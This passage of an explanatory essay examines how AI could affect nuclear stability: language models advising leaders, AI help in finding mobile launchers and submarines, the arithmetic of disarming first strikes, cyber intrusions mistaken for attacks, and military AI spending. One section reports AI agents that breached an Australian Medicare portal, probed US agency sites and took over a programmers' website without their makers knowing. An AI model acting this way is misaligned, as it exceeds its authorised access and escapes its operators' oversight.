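An essay in AI Frontiers makes the more basic objection that no leader would let a machine decide on nuclear war or follow its advice against his own judgement. It argues that politicians are usually confident in themselves, and that authoritarian rulers are even less inclined to share power. The essay cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects, none of which involved nuclear decisions. It also argues that armed forces want AI to find and hit moving targets, whereas they usually choose nuclear targets in advance.

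The objection is persuasive about the launch decision itself, which Payne agrees nobody proposes giving to a language model, but it is less persuasive about advice. Jensen and colleagues reply that models can shape the assessments and options that reach a leader, even if a human always decides. A president with seven minutes to think would have to rely heavily on the options staff had prepared.

AI Frontiers also gives a reason to take this reply seriously. It notes that leaders under time pressure tend to fix on the first ideas they hear, and that many of the most dangerous American proposals in the Cuban missile crisis came in its early days. If a model drafts the first list of options, even a very confident leader will start from that list. Maven already uses language models that can suggest courses of action, and automation bias could make the officers who pass on those suggestions less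 likely to object to them.

How much this matters depends on whether a model's advice changes what people decide, which none of these studies tested. Experienced officers might dismiss a reckless suggestion, as missile-warning crews dismissed their computers' false alarms in 1979 and 1980. But those crews could check the alarms against independent sensors, and an officer has no similar way to check a model's well-argued case for making a nuclear threat.

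Staff could help a little by putting each question to several models, several times, with the options in a different order, and showing the leader how much the answers varied. Software could do this quickly, but somebody has to decide to do it. Before the strike on the school in Minab, some of the people involved assumed the software was already making the checks they needed.

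## Could AI make a disarming first strike possible?

A disarming first strike is a surprise attack that destroys so many of an enemy's nuclear weapons that it can't retaliate. AI could help with the hardest part, finding mobile weapons. AI probably won't make such a strike a reasonable risk against the United States, Russia or China, unless one country's AI improves so fast that its rivals have no time to respond. North Korea's small arsenal is less safe. The more immediate danger is that governments will fear a disarming strike long before anyone can carry one out, and will build more weapons and keep them readier to fire.

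### What an attacker would have to destroy

The nine nuclear-armed states had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, and 4,012 of those were on missiles or at bases with aircraft. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert. Russia and the United States owned about 83% of the stockpiled warheads. China had around 620 and North Korea perhaps 60.

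States protect their nuclear missiles in different ways. A silo is a concrete shaft in a known place, so it relies on its strength to survive an attack. A mobile launcher is a large truck that carries a missile along roads and hides under netting, in tunnels or beneath bridges. A missile submarine can hide underwater for months. Russia and China have all three, the United States has silos and submarines but no mobile launchers, and Britain has only submarines.

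An attacker has to find all of these weapons, keep track of them until its own warheads arrive, and hit them at almost the same time, because the defender can fire whatever is left. It then has to shoot down any that survive or prevent their launch.

The American political scientists Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that technology is making a disarming first strike much easier. More accurate warheads have weakened the protection that silos give. A blast's destructive radius grows only with the cube root of its power, so halving the distance by which a warhead misses does as much as making it eight times as powerful. Better remote sensing has also weakened concealment. The argument about accuracy doesn't depend on AI, which matters more for finding hidden weapons.

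### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

If an attacker has probability k of destroying each of n launchers, independently of the others, the chance of destroying them all is kⁿ, and on average n(1 − k) survive. The table shows the results for 100 launchers.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
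| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

A 95% success rate against 100 nuclear missiles would leave five, though the same rate would be excellent in most kinds of warfare. Even at 99%, the attacker would more likely than not face retaliation.

Firing more warheads cannot make up for uncertainty about where a launcher is. If each warhead has a 90% chance of destroying a launcher that is where the attacker thinks it is, two warheads have a 99% chance. But if the attacker has the right place only 95% of the time, no number of warheads aimed at that place can raise the overall chance above 95%. Li and Wu (2024), in *U.S. strategy of damage limitation vis-à-vis China*, argue that changing the number of American or Chinese warheads by half would make little difference to how many Chinese weapons survived, but that better American intelligence could make a large difference.

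If the attacker uses the same software to find every launcher, the strikes on them are unlikely to succeed or fail independently. Suppose an attack destroys all 100 launchers 99% of the time and misses all of them the other 1%. One launcher survives on average, as in the middle row, but the chance of complete success is 99%. If the attack fails, the attacker faces the whole arsenal.

Shared errors are more troubling when the attacker doesn't know about them. An attacker might believe its odds are those in the bottom row when its software has a 10% chance of being fooled by a trick that hides half the launchers. Its real chance of complete success would then be 81%, with a 10% chance that about 50 missiles survive. Years of peacetime tracking might not reveal the weakness, because a sensible defender would save its best trick for a war.

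### Finding mobile launchers

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace examined these problems in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025. They doubt that AI will end nuclear deterrence, but in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, they explained why AI seems well suited to finding mobile launchers. The United States probably collects far more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. China also parades its launchers through Beijing, which gives engineers pictures for training software to recognise them.

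Faster recognition would shrink the area an attacker has to bomb. A launcher that can drive in any direction could be anywhere in a circle whose radius is the launcher's speed multiplied by the time since it was last seen. In the table, each warhead destroys any launcher within 4 kilometres. The table's figures are invented and don't account for roads or the gaps between blasts.

| Time from last sighting to impact | Launcher's speed | Possible area | Warheads needed |
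|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 40 km/h | 1,260 km² | about 25 |
| 10 minutes | 40 km/h | 140 km² | about 3 |
| 10 minutes | 80 km/h | 560 km² | about 11 |

Destroying 100 launchers at 25 warheads each would take 2,500 warheads, more than half of all those deployed in the world. Cutting the delay to ten minutes reduces the total to about 300. But the delay includes the flight of the attacker's missile, which can take nearly half an hour from the American mainland. To reach ten minutes, the attacker would have to fire from much closer or correct the missile's aim in flight. The defender can respond more simply by moving launchers faster, since doubling a launcher's speed quadruples the area the attacker must cover.

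In his 2021 doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, MacDonald estimated what it would take to track launchers with radar satellites. He simulated groups of satellites, modelled the attacker's uncertainty about each launcher's position, and calculated how to cover the resulting areas with warheads. Tracking would take 50 or more satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars. The satellites would also be vulnerable to countermeasures that were cheap or already available, so he thought they were unlikely to upset the nuclear balance. Cheaper satellites may make his cost estimate out of date, but they would not remove the countermeasures.

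Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, doubted that a proposed American radar system could track China's DF-31 launchers if China took fairly simple precautions. But he did not think the launchers were certain to survive a nuclear attack, because the American arsenal was so large. An attacker with enough warheads can make up for some uncertainty about where to aim. Bracken (2020), in *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, argues that major powers are increasingly able to destroy such missiles.

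The defender can use very simple tricks, such as hanging netting over roads, building decoys, or moving at night and under cloud. In wartime it could also strike the attacker's satellites, though this would be a dangerous escalation. Thomson (1995) recounts in *Satellite Vulnerability* that Iraq hid many of its Scud missile launchers from the United States in the 1991 Gulf War. He adds that a country can track reconnaissance satellites and plan its concealment around them. Tracking would be less useful against a group of satellites large enough that one was always overhead. AI would also have made the search for Scuds easier, since software could have checked many more images.

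But AI can also help the side that is hiding. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises Edward Geist's argument that AI may be a "fog of war machine" that makes deception more effective. This seems plausible for mobile launchers. The defender knows which trucks are real, can test its decoys against its own recognition software, and only needs to create enough doubt to make the attacker's count unreliable.

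### Finding submarines

Submarines are harder to find than trucks because seawater blocks radar and almost all other electromagnetic signals. Searchers rely mainly on sound, which the ocean distorts and masks with noise. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with one another underwater.

AI might help find submarines by combining weak evidence from many instruments, a technique called sensor fusion. Software could compare sonar recordings with the small magnetic disturbances caused by a steel hull and the faint surface wakes that satellites detect. Underwater drones could carry more of the sensors. A signal too weak to mean anything by itself might then stand out because several instruments detected it in the same place.

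Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined the technologies most often said to threaten missile submarines, including quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only the use of AI to process passive sonar (listening without sending out a signal) could improve detection, and only gradually. He considers a real threat to the submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

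*Transparent Oceans?* (2020), an Australian study, was more pessimistic about the longer term. It concluded that hiding from new detection methods might become impossible by the 2050s, when submarines that countries are building now will still be in service. Sanchez's conclusion seems the better guide to the next couple of decades, since he tested the technologies that people propose, but AI may help to invent sensors that he could not have tested.

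The dispute also depends on which country's submarines are being targeted. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *Correspondence*, objected that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid basis for thinking American missile submarines were vulnerable. Those submarines sail straight into enormous oceans, while Chinese ones have to pass through straits between islands that the United States and its allies control, where the US can place sensors on the seabed. Li and Wu cite a 2009 American assessment that China's Type 094 submarine was noisier than the Cold War-era Soviet Delta III.

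China is making its submarines quieter and giving them longer-range missiles. The JL-2 missile, with a reported range of 7,200 kilometres, could not reach the continental United States from the Chinese coast. The US government believes the JL-2's successor, the JL-3, is probably already in service. A submarine whose missiles have enough range can stay near the Chinese coast, where China's aircraft, ships and sensors can keep enemy anti-submarine forces away.

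Better underwater sensors can strengthen deterrence. Stefanick (2025) points out in *Undersea nuclear forces* that the same sensors and drones can protect missile submarines or threaten them. Clark and Walton report that China and Russia have already fitted their home waters with sensor networks that could stop American submarines from tracking Chinese and Russian ones. The Chinese network might also find some American submarines in the western Pacific, but American missile submarines can patrol elsewhere.

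A small submarine fleet gives the attacker fewer targets to miss. An attacker with a 90% chance of destroying each of six submarines has a 53% chance of destroying them all, compared with 0.6% for 100 launchers, even at a higher success rate per launcher. But missing one submarine is much worse for the attacker than missing one launcher, because a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

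### Missile defence and "left of launch"

China has far more warheads than American missile defences could stop. According to Li and Wu, the system that protects the US mainland has between 44 and 64 interceptors. If it fires four at each incoming warhead, 64 interceptors can deal with only 16. But Li and Wu argue that the defences should be compared with the warheads China would have left after an American first strike, which might be very few.

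Missile defenses could make a disarming first strike much more likely to succeed. Suppose a strike has an independent 95% chance of destroying each of 100 missiles, and each missile carries one warhead. The strike alone has a 0.6% chance of preventing all retaliation. If the attacker then fires four interceptors at each surviving warhead, and each interceptor has an independent 50% chance of hitting, the four together stop the warhead about 94% of the time. This raises the chance of preventing all retaliation to about 73%.

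Decoys can reverse the result. If five surviving missiles each release one warhead and 12 convincing balloons, the defence has 64 interceptors for 65 objects. It can fire only about one interceptor at each object, and the chance of stopping all five warheads falls to about 3%.

AI might be good at telling warheads from decoy balloons, especially with several radars. Li and Wu explain that a decoy needs to look like a warhead only from the front if every radar is ahead of it. An American radar in South Korea could see the backs of Chinese warheads on their way to the United States, so China would have to disguise both ends. Software could combine the radars' views, but it would need good examples to learn from, and China could mislead it by making its missile tests look different from a real attack.

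New interceptors also take years to build, and rivals can see them being built. SIPRI reports an estimate that Golden Dome, the Trump administration's planned missile-defence system, would cost $1.2 trillion. Winter-Levy gave a figure of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but certainly not Russia's. Russia and China could respond with more missiles and decoys, or with weapons that avoid the defences, such as Russia's nuclear-armed underwater drone.

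"Left of launch" operations try to stop a missile before it takes off, by destroying its launcher or disrupting the systems needed to fire it. Atlantic Council (2017) presents this as taking the fight "to the source" when purely defensive systems can't keep up. An attacker would have to find the launchers before destroying them, which involves all the difficulties above. A cyberattack on command systems might delay retaliation and give the attacker more time to search, but it would be very hard to test without alerting the target.

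Even cutting off all of a government's communications might not prevent retaliation. British submarine commanders carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell them to strike back if Britain has been destroyed. Left-of-launch methods also create an incentive to act early, because they are useless once the missiles have been launched.

### Would deterrence survive a large AI lead?

Lalwani and Winter-Levy conclude that nuclear deterrence will probably survive AI. An attacker would need to disable silos, launchers, submarines and command posts at the same time, while the defender could preserve its deterrent by protecting a few weapons, often with low-tech methods. The attacker also could not rehearse against the real targets. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust, without question, an AI system that reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons. It is hard to imagine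 a president doing so in peacetime.

This argument relies on the defender having time to respond. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) replies that a large lead in AI could make a disarming strike possible. Lalwani herself told 80,000 Hours that very rapid AI progress "could really change the calculus".

Cold War submarine tracking is a partial precedent. Winter-Levy, citing research by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, says that from the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was at times much better at tracking Soviet submarines than most people realised. The Soviet Union was slow to make its submarines quieter and to change how it used them. The advantage never enabled the United States to disarm the Soviet Union, but the episode shows that a state can become more vulnerable for years without fully adapting.

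AI could open such a gap faster if the data it needed already existed. Better software might find launchers in satellite images taken the week before, and the defender would see no new satellite or interceptor to warn it. Progress that depended on thousands of underwater sensors would be much slower and easier to notice. The reply to Lalwani and Winter-Levy is therefore strongest for mobile launchers and command networks, and weakest for submarines. Russia, China and the United States all have submarines, so the leader in AI would still risk terrible retaliation.

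A severe crisis might change how much risk a leader will accept. A president who expects peace to continue would be irrational to accept a 27% chance of nuclear retaliation, but one who believes an enemy launch is imminent might accept it to limit the damage. AI could therefore lower the threshold for preemption even if a first strike always carried some risk of retaliation.

North Korea is the most plausible target for a disarming first strike. Its arsenal is small, and American missile defence is meant to stop an attack of that size. But North Korea could still hit South Korea or Japan with shorter-range nuclear missiles.

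### How fear can change an arsenal

An attacker and a defender can draw opposite conclusions from the same odds. If a strike has a 37% chance of destroying the defender's whole arsenal, the 63% chance of failure would normally deter the attacker, but the defender still sees a rival with more than a one-in-three chance of disarming it. NIDS's *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes some optimists who argue that even a vulnerable arsenal deters, because a small chance of retaliation is frightening enough. They may be right about most attackers, but few governments want to depend on an enemy's caution for their survival.

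Chinese researchers have made this argument about AI for years. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026), a SIPRI study, describes a 2018 report from Tsinghua University. The Tsinghua report says that AI can cause instability by weakening the credibility of a country's retaliation, even if it doesn't destroy the country's ability to retaliate. Its main example is American technology for tracking mobile launchers, which it says worries both China and Russia.

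It then describes how the fear could increase the pressure on leaders to strike first, or lead them to build more dangerous weapons and rush unsafe AI into service. Defenders could blind the enemy's sensors or deceive its software, but those steps could also cause misjudgements. A state might come to think it had to choose between attacking too early and losing the war.

But the same report also suggests that better reconnaissance could give distrustful governments more reliable information about each other, and that stronger silos could offset some of the danger. A scholar at Dalian Maritime University argued in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable and help verify arms control agreements. These are academic opinions, partly shaped by American writing on the subject. They show that the worry exists among Chinese experts, but not how much weight China's leaders give it.

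SIPRI says that by January 2026 China had loaded hundreds of missiles into three large silo fields and was finishing 30 more silos elsewhere. China is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country, but even if it had 1,000 warheads in 2030, that would be only about a quarter of either the American or the Russian stockpile. China and India may also now sometimes keep a few warheads on missiles in peacetime, which would allow a quick launch.

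Li and Wu say that China's modernisation is partly a response to American missile defence, submarine hunting and space radar. Those programmes go back decades, which fits the timing but also means that AI cannot be the original cause, although it may make the old fears of a disarming strike more credible. China could also have other reasons to want a larger arsenal, such as prestige or more freedom to fight a conventional war.

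Building more missiles is one of the safer responses to this fear, because more would survive and the leader could still wait to see whether an attack is real. But the United States may then want more warheads to cover the new targets, especially now that the New START treaty no longer limits its forces or Russia's. SIPRI reports that American advocates of nuclear expansion already cite China's new deployments as a reason to add weapons. Lieber and Press recommend that the United States improve its counterforce weapons and avoid reducing its arsenal. Following that advice would give China further cause for alarm.

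With launch on warning, a country can save almost its whole force without building more missiles, provided the warning arrives in time. China's November 2025 white paper on arms control lists early warning and "rapid response" among the capabilities it is developing, while repeating the promise never to use nuclear weapons first. This does not prove that China has adopted launch on warning. If it did, its missiles would be less vulnerable to American targeting software, but the risk of China launching them because of a false alarm would increase.

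## Could an AI cyber operation be taken for the start of a war?

A country that plans to launch on warning depends on satellites and communications, and an enemy can interfere with both without firing a missile. If the country finds an intruder in those systems, it can't easily tell whether the intruder is only spying or preparing to disable them. States have tolerated a lot of hacking in peacetime, and there is little sign that AI has changed this. The danger is much greater in a conventional war between nuclear powers, when an intrusion could look like the first step of a nuclear attack. An AI system might also carry out an intrusion that no government ordered, and that would be very hard to prove in time.

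### Shared satellites and networks

Cyber operations could have nuclear consequences mainly because nuclear and conventional forces are entangled. *Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton 2018) argues that non-nuclear weapons can increasingly threaten the warning and command systems that these forces share, including satellites and sites far from the fighting. Hacking is even more ambiguous than bombing, because the access that lets a spy read messages may also let him block them. The Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* argues that states want to enter a rival's nuclear command network for intelligence in peacetime and for counterforce in war, though gaining covert control of one is extremely difficult.

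Suppose the United States and China are fighting over Taiwan with conventional weapons only.

1. American early-warning satellites detect Chinese conventional missiles, which helps American ships shoot them down. China therefore wants to know what the satellites can see.
2. Chinese hackers enter the computers of a ground station that receives the satellites' data.
3. American technicians find them. They can tell that the hackers could cut off the data, but not whether Beijing plans to.
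4. The same data would give the first warning of a nuclear attack, so officers tell the president that China may be preparing one.
5. The president puts nuclear bombers on alert.
6. China's leaders know that they ordered only spying, so they suspect that the United States is preparing to strike first.

Acton calls the mistake in step 4 "misinterpreted warning". He also describes a "damage-limitation window". The United States might fear that once its satellites were blinded, it could no longer limit the damage of a nuclear war by, for instance, destroying Chinese missiles before launch. It might therefore act while it still could.

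Losing the satellites would also remove the option of launching on warning. If radar gave the first report, at minute 10 of Blair's timeline, the president's briefing would end at about minute 19 instead of minute 10. The first warheads would land at minute 27, but the last land-based missiles could not leave before minute 29, even if the president decided instantly.

An intrusion should alarm a government less when rivals routinely spy on its networks. Suppose leaders see a 5% chance that a nuclear attack is coming, and think an enemy planning one would be in their network 90% of the time. If rivals who are not planning an attack are in the network 30% of the time, finding an intrusion raises the leaders' estimate to about 14%. If such rivals are there only 3% of the time, the estimate rises to about 61%. AI could therefore make each discovery less alarming by making intrusions more common.

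### A wargame with 580 players

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, tested how people would behave if they could hack a rival's nuclear command system, or if the rival could hack theirs. They ran a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams at locations including the US Naval War College, Harvard, Norway and Thailand. About 71% of the players were American. More than half had at least 15 years of professional experience, but only about one in six had nuclear expertise.

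Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country. In the first crisis, an equally strong neighbour stirred up an uprising in a disputed region and claimed the territory. In the second, the neighbour invaded and was considering a preemptive nuclear strike. Teams wrote a plan for each crisis, choosing from 16 types of action. No opponent responded to their plans.

Schneider and colleagues randomly gave teams an "exploit", a "vulnerability", both or neither. An exploit was a cyber weapon that would very probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons, for an unknown length of time. A vulnerability meant the neighbour had the same weapon against the team.

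| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first crisis | Used its exploit, second crisis | Used nuclear weapons, second crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | – | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | – | 0% |

The vulnerable teams did not strike early, although much of the literature predicts that vulnerable states will, for fear of losing the ability to strike at all. Among players whose team had only a vulnerability, 60% in the first crisis and 48% in the second thought it had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some of this restraint may be fragile, because players explained that they doubted their weapons would work. A government that regained control of its missiles would lose that reason to hold back.

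The exploit emboldened people. Of the 43 teams that planned counterforce attacks in the second crisis, 39 included a cyberattack on nuclear command, and 19 of those combined it with other attacks, such as air strikes. Schneider and colleagues connect this with what the political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay call the cyber commitment problem. A cyber weapon may stop working at any moment, so its owner is tempted to use bombs or missiles while the enemy can't respond. In the preemption formula, the exploit raises the value of striking first, but only while it works.

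Some teams responded to vulnerability by automating nuclear launch or delegating authority to lower commanders, though Schneider and colleagues don't report how many. One team authorised commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons against either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its command system, and planned to tell the neighbour about this policy. Under that policy, a malfunctioning program that disabled the command system by mistake could start a nuclear war.

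The nuclear results rest on few teams. If the four groups were about equal in size, roughly six teams with only an exploit used nuclear weapons, as did three teams with both. The difference between six and three could easily be due to chance. But if exploits had no effect, the chance that all nine teams would have had one is only about 1 in 500.

The size of the effect in a real crisis is much less certain. The researchers deliberately made the exploit stronger than a real one is likely to be. They also told teams that it would probably work, so teams that used it were not necessarily overconfident. Just over 30% of the teams without an exploit still included one in their plan for the second crisis, which is better evidence of overconfidence.

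### Why hacking has seldom led to fighting

Schneider and colleagues also review earlier case studies, experiments and wargames, which provide little or no evidence that cyber operations make crises more violent. In a survey of 800 people reported by The Monkey Cage (2018), a political science blog, about 52% chose to de-escalate a fictional crisis, 30% chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% wanted to go further.

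Strategists call a boundary that both sides hesitate to cross a "firebreak". There is one between conventional and nuclear weapons, and there seems to be another between hacking and bombing. The Hoover Institution (2019), a research centre at Stanford University, has called managing such thresholds vital to American cyber strategy. In *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*, Lonergan explains why hacking tends not to cross them. Secrecy and deniability give leaders time to calm down, and a state that is collecting useful intelligence may not want to lose its access by attacking. But Lonergan makes an exception for threats to nuclear command and control.

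This evidence is compatible with the wargame because the historical record mostly shows how victims respond to hacking, while the wargame shows what attackers are willing to do. Many players used the exploit because they thought it less escalatory than other attacks. Leaders who learn from years of ordinary hacking that it is fairly safe may assume that hacking nuclear networks is too, although there is no comparable public record for it.

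A recent case fits the general pattern. *The New York Times* reported on 4 December 2026 that hackers linked to China had used an AI tool called Artex to breach several US agencies, including networks used by the CIA and FBI (The Straits Times, *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*). The claim came from unnamed American officials, and China denied it. President Trump had already played down Chinese espionage before his November summit with Xi Jinping, telling an interviewer, "We spy on China, they spy on us" (enikos.gr, *New York Times*, 2026).

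### Cheaper, faster and more numerous intrusions

Artex is free to download and automates much of an intrusion. According to Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm*, the FBI warned on 13 November that some intruders using it had gained high-level access to a network in under three hours. The article also reports that researchers had found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed online. Less skilled groups can therefore attempt more, and defenders have less time to notice an intrusion.

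More operations also mean more accidents. Suppose each operation against a rival's military has a 1 in 1,000 chance of straying into a network that also serves nuclear forces. A state that runs 100 operations a year has about a 10% chance of at least one such accident. If AI lets it run 5,000, the chance is over 99%. Routine spying on nuclear networks may make discoveries less alarming in peacetime, but it would do little to reduce the alarm if an accident happened during a war.

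### Intrusions that nobody ordered

An AI agent is a language model that can carry out tasks by itself, using tools to search websites or run programs, for example. In June 2026, during an internal test, the American company OpenAI asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. This may have been the first known hack of a government website by an AI agent, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The table follows Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on documents the government gave parliament, and adds the date of the public announcement.

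| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Australian staff read the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |
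| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and set up a taskforce that would also consider whether anyone had broken the law. His deputy described the impact as "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Australia treated the matter as a dispute with a company. It had little reason to do otherwise, since the company came from a close ally, the target was harmless and OpenAI had admitted responsibility.

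OpenAI's agents also interacted with US government websites that summer. Researchers at Transluce, an AI research firm, found that one agent had tried and failed to hack the Education Department's site. Other agents took data from the Census Bureau's site and shared data from the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI denied that any of this was a breach. The agencies reported no loss of private data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026) adds that Transluce could not clearly attribute some of the activity to OpenAI.

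There is one example of a rival's security service responding to such behaviour. In September, China's Ministry of State Security commented on OpenAI agents that had reportedly taken over a German programmers' website and posted more than 10,000 messages there. In *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, the ministry presents the incident as a failure of AI safety and does not accuse the US government. But the site was not Chinese, and the ministry commented months later, in peacetime.

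These agents belonged to companies and had no military task, so the cases are poor evidence of how often a military system would exceed its orders. They are better evidence that an operator may not know what its system has done. Conger, Swanson and Kang report in *OpenAI’s systems meddled with US government sites after going rogue* that the makers found out only afterwards in all the known cases, which also involve Anthropic, Google and Meta.

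### The first hour

American and Chinese experts warn in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) that an AI system that interfered with nuclear command could leave Washington or Beijing with minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. The suspected government could call to say that the act was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. In the first hour, "still under investigation" will often be the only honest answer, because a government that hasn't checked can only guess that its system acted without orders, and may have to retract a denial.

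The victim would have little reason to believe a denial alone, because a guilty government would also deny ordering the attack. Suppose the victim thinks there is a 50% chance that the attack was deliberate. If guilty and innocent governments are equally likely to deny ordering it, the denial leaves the estimate at 50%.

An action is better evidence of innocence if a guilty government would lose more by taking it than an innocent one. For example, the accused state could shut down the system and help the victim remove the intruder. If 80% of innocent governments would do this within an hour but only 10% of guilty ones would, then the estimated chance of guilt falls to about 11% when the accused government does it. These numbers are invented, and even innocent governments might hesitate, because a cyber weapon often loses its value once an enemy has seen it, as War on the Rocks explains. An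 attacker could also give up one way into the network and keep another.

The message may also go unanswered, as American calls to Chinese officials about the suspected spy balloon did in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University thinks Chinese officials may take days to agree on a response, which would limit the value of the AI incident line that American officials announced in September 2026.

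Investigators are unlikely to attribute an operation in time to settle whether it is the start of a war. They first have to identify the tool, then the group using it, then the government behind the group. In the Artex case, the FBI's public alert named the tool but did not connect it to the breaches of US agencies or to China. Three weeks later, the accusation still came from unnamed officials. With an AI agent, investigators would also have to establish whether anyone gave the order. The best evidence would be the operator's records, but the victim can't see them and might suspect they were fake if the operator released them.

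Naming a culprit can make restraint harder. Kreps and Das found in *Warring from the virtual to the real* that Americans were more willing to support retaliation when both political parties agreed on who was responsible.

The victim will therefore probably have to choose a response before it knows who acted, or why. It can risk waiting if its nuclear forces would survive and still receive orders. Schneider and colleagues recommend command networks with fewer central hubs and more alternative routes, which would also make an attacker less confident of cutting off those orders. By contrast, the team that promised nuclear retaliation for an attack on its command system left its commanders no reason to wait for an explanation.

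## Is there a military AI arms race, and is it unstable?

The United States, China and Russia are competing to use AI in war, but whether this is an arms race depends on the definition. In 2021 a leading sceptic argued, reasonably at the time, that governments spent too little on military AI for the term to fit. American budget requests have since grown so much that this argument no longer settles the matter. But nobody has shown that Chinese spending has surged to match, or that the two countries are arming mainly in response to each other. It is also unclear whether the competition will level off. The better-supported worry is that governments will put systems into service before testing them properly because they believe they are in a race.

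### The case against the label

The political scientist Michael Wallace gave a strict definition of an arms race in 1979. Two or more rivals of roughly comparable strength must increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, and because of each other, not for domestic reasons. He took 4–5% a year after inflation as normal growth. In an arms race, growth is above 10% and can reach 25%.

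In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) applied this test to AI. Scharre is a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team behind the first American policy on autonomous weapons. He cited an estimate that AI research made up about $5 billion of the 2020 US defence budget, or 0.7%. He also argued that AI, like electricity, is a general-purpose technology that countries would adopt even without military rivals. He still thought the competition was dangerous, but called it a security dilemma rather than an arms race.

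He still held this view in October 2025, when he told 80,000 Hours that the competition was "clearly not an arms race". He estimated that AI made up about 1% of the US defence budget, based on a count that was a couple of years old. In his view, the real contest is over adoption, because a lead of six to 12 months for American laboratories over Chinese ones hardly matters if the US military is at least five years behind those American laboratories.

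The budget share doesn't answer Wallace's question, which was about growth, because an item that takes up 0.7% of a budget could still be doubling every year. But Wallace measured total military spending, so a race in a single technology might not show up in his figures until it was very large.

### American money and orders

The Pentagon has requested about $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group for 2027, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon's New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026). That is about 240 times the roughly $226 million the group had previously received. The Pentagon's requests for drones and counter-drone systems total about $74 billion. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Signals New Autonomous Warfare Sub-Unified Command* lists $53.6 billion for drones and an "additional" $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems. This probably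 counts the same money twice, because the $53.6 billion and the $20.6 billion for counter-drone systems already add up to the $74 billion total.

This partly answers Scharre, because $54 billion would be more than 5% of a $1 trillion defence budget, which is hard to dismiss as a low priority. But Congress may cut the request, and it covers many drones that people steer by remote control, not AI alone. The group's earlier budget almost certainly left out most of the drones the armed services were already buying, which makes the growth look bigger than it was. Also, $39.2 billion of the request is for investments over several years. If the Pentagon spread that part over five years, the group would get about $22 billion in the first year, still nearly 100 times what it had before.

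The government's orders openly use the language of racing. In the strategy the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the armed forces to become "AI-first" and said he wanted them to have the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any non-statutory requirement, and the strategy lists testing and certification among the possible obstacles. It also tells staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means that an AI system does what its users intend. A presidential memorandum in June replaced the Biden administration's rules for AI in national security. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes this as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption.

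On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, the highest rank now in use. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Military Times, 2026) reports that it will have some of the powers of a separate armed service, and that the Pentagon will test systems in exercises and, "when possible", in combat. *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch 'Autonomous Warfare Command' To Leverage 'Super Intelligence'* (Weeks, 2026) reports that the Pentagon hopes to launch the command by October 2027 and needs Congress to approve it. The command is separate from a smaller one with a similar name that US Southern Command announced in April, as reported by DefenseScoop.

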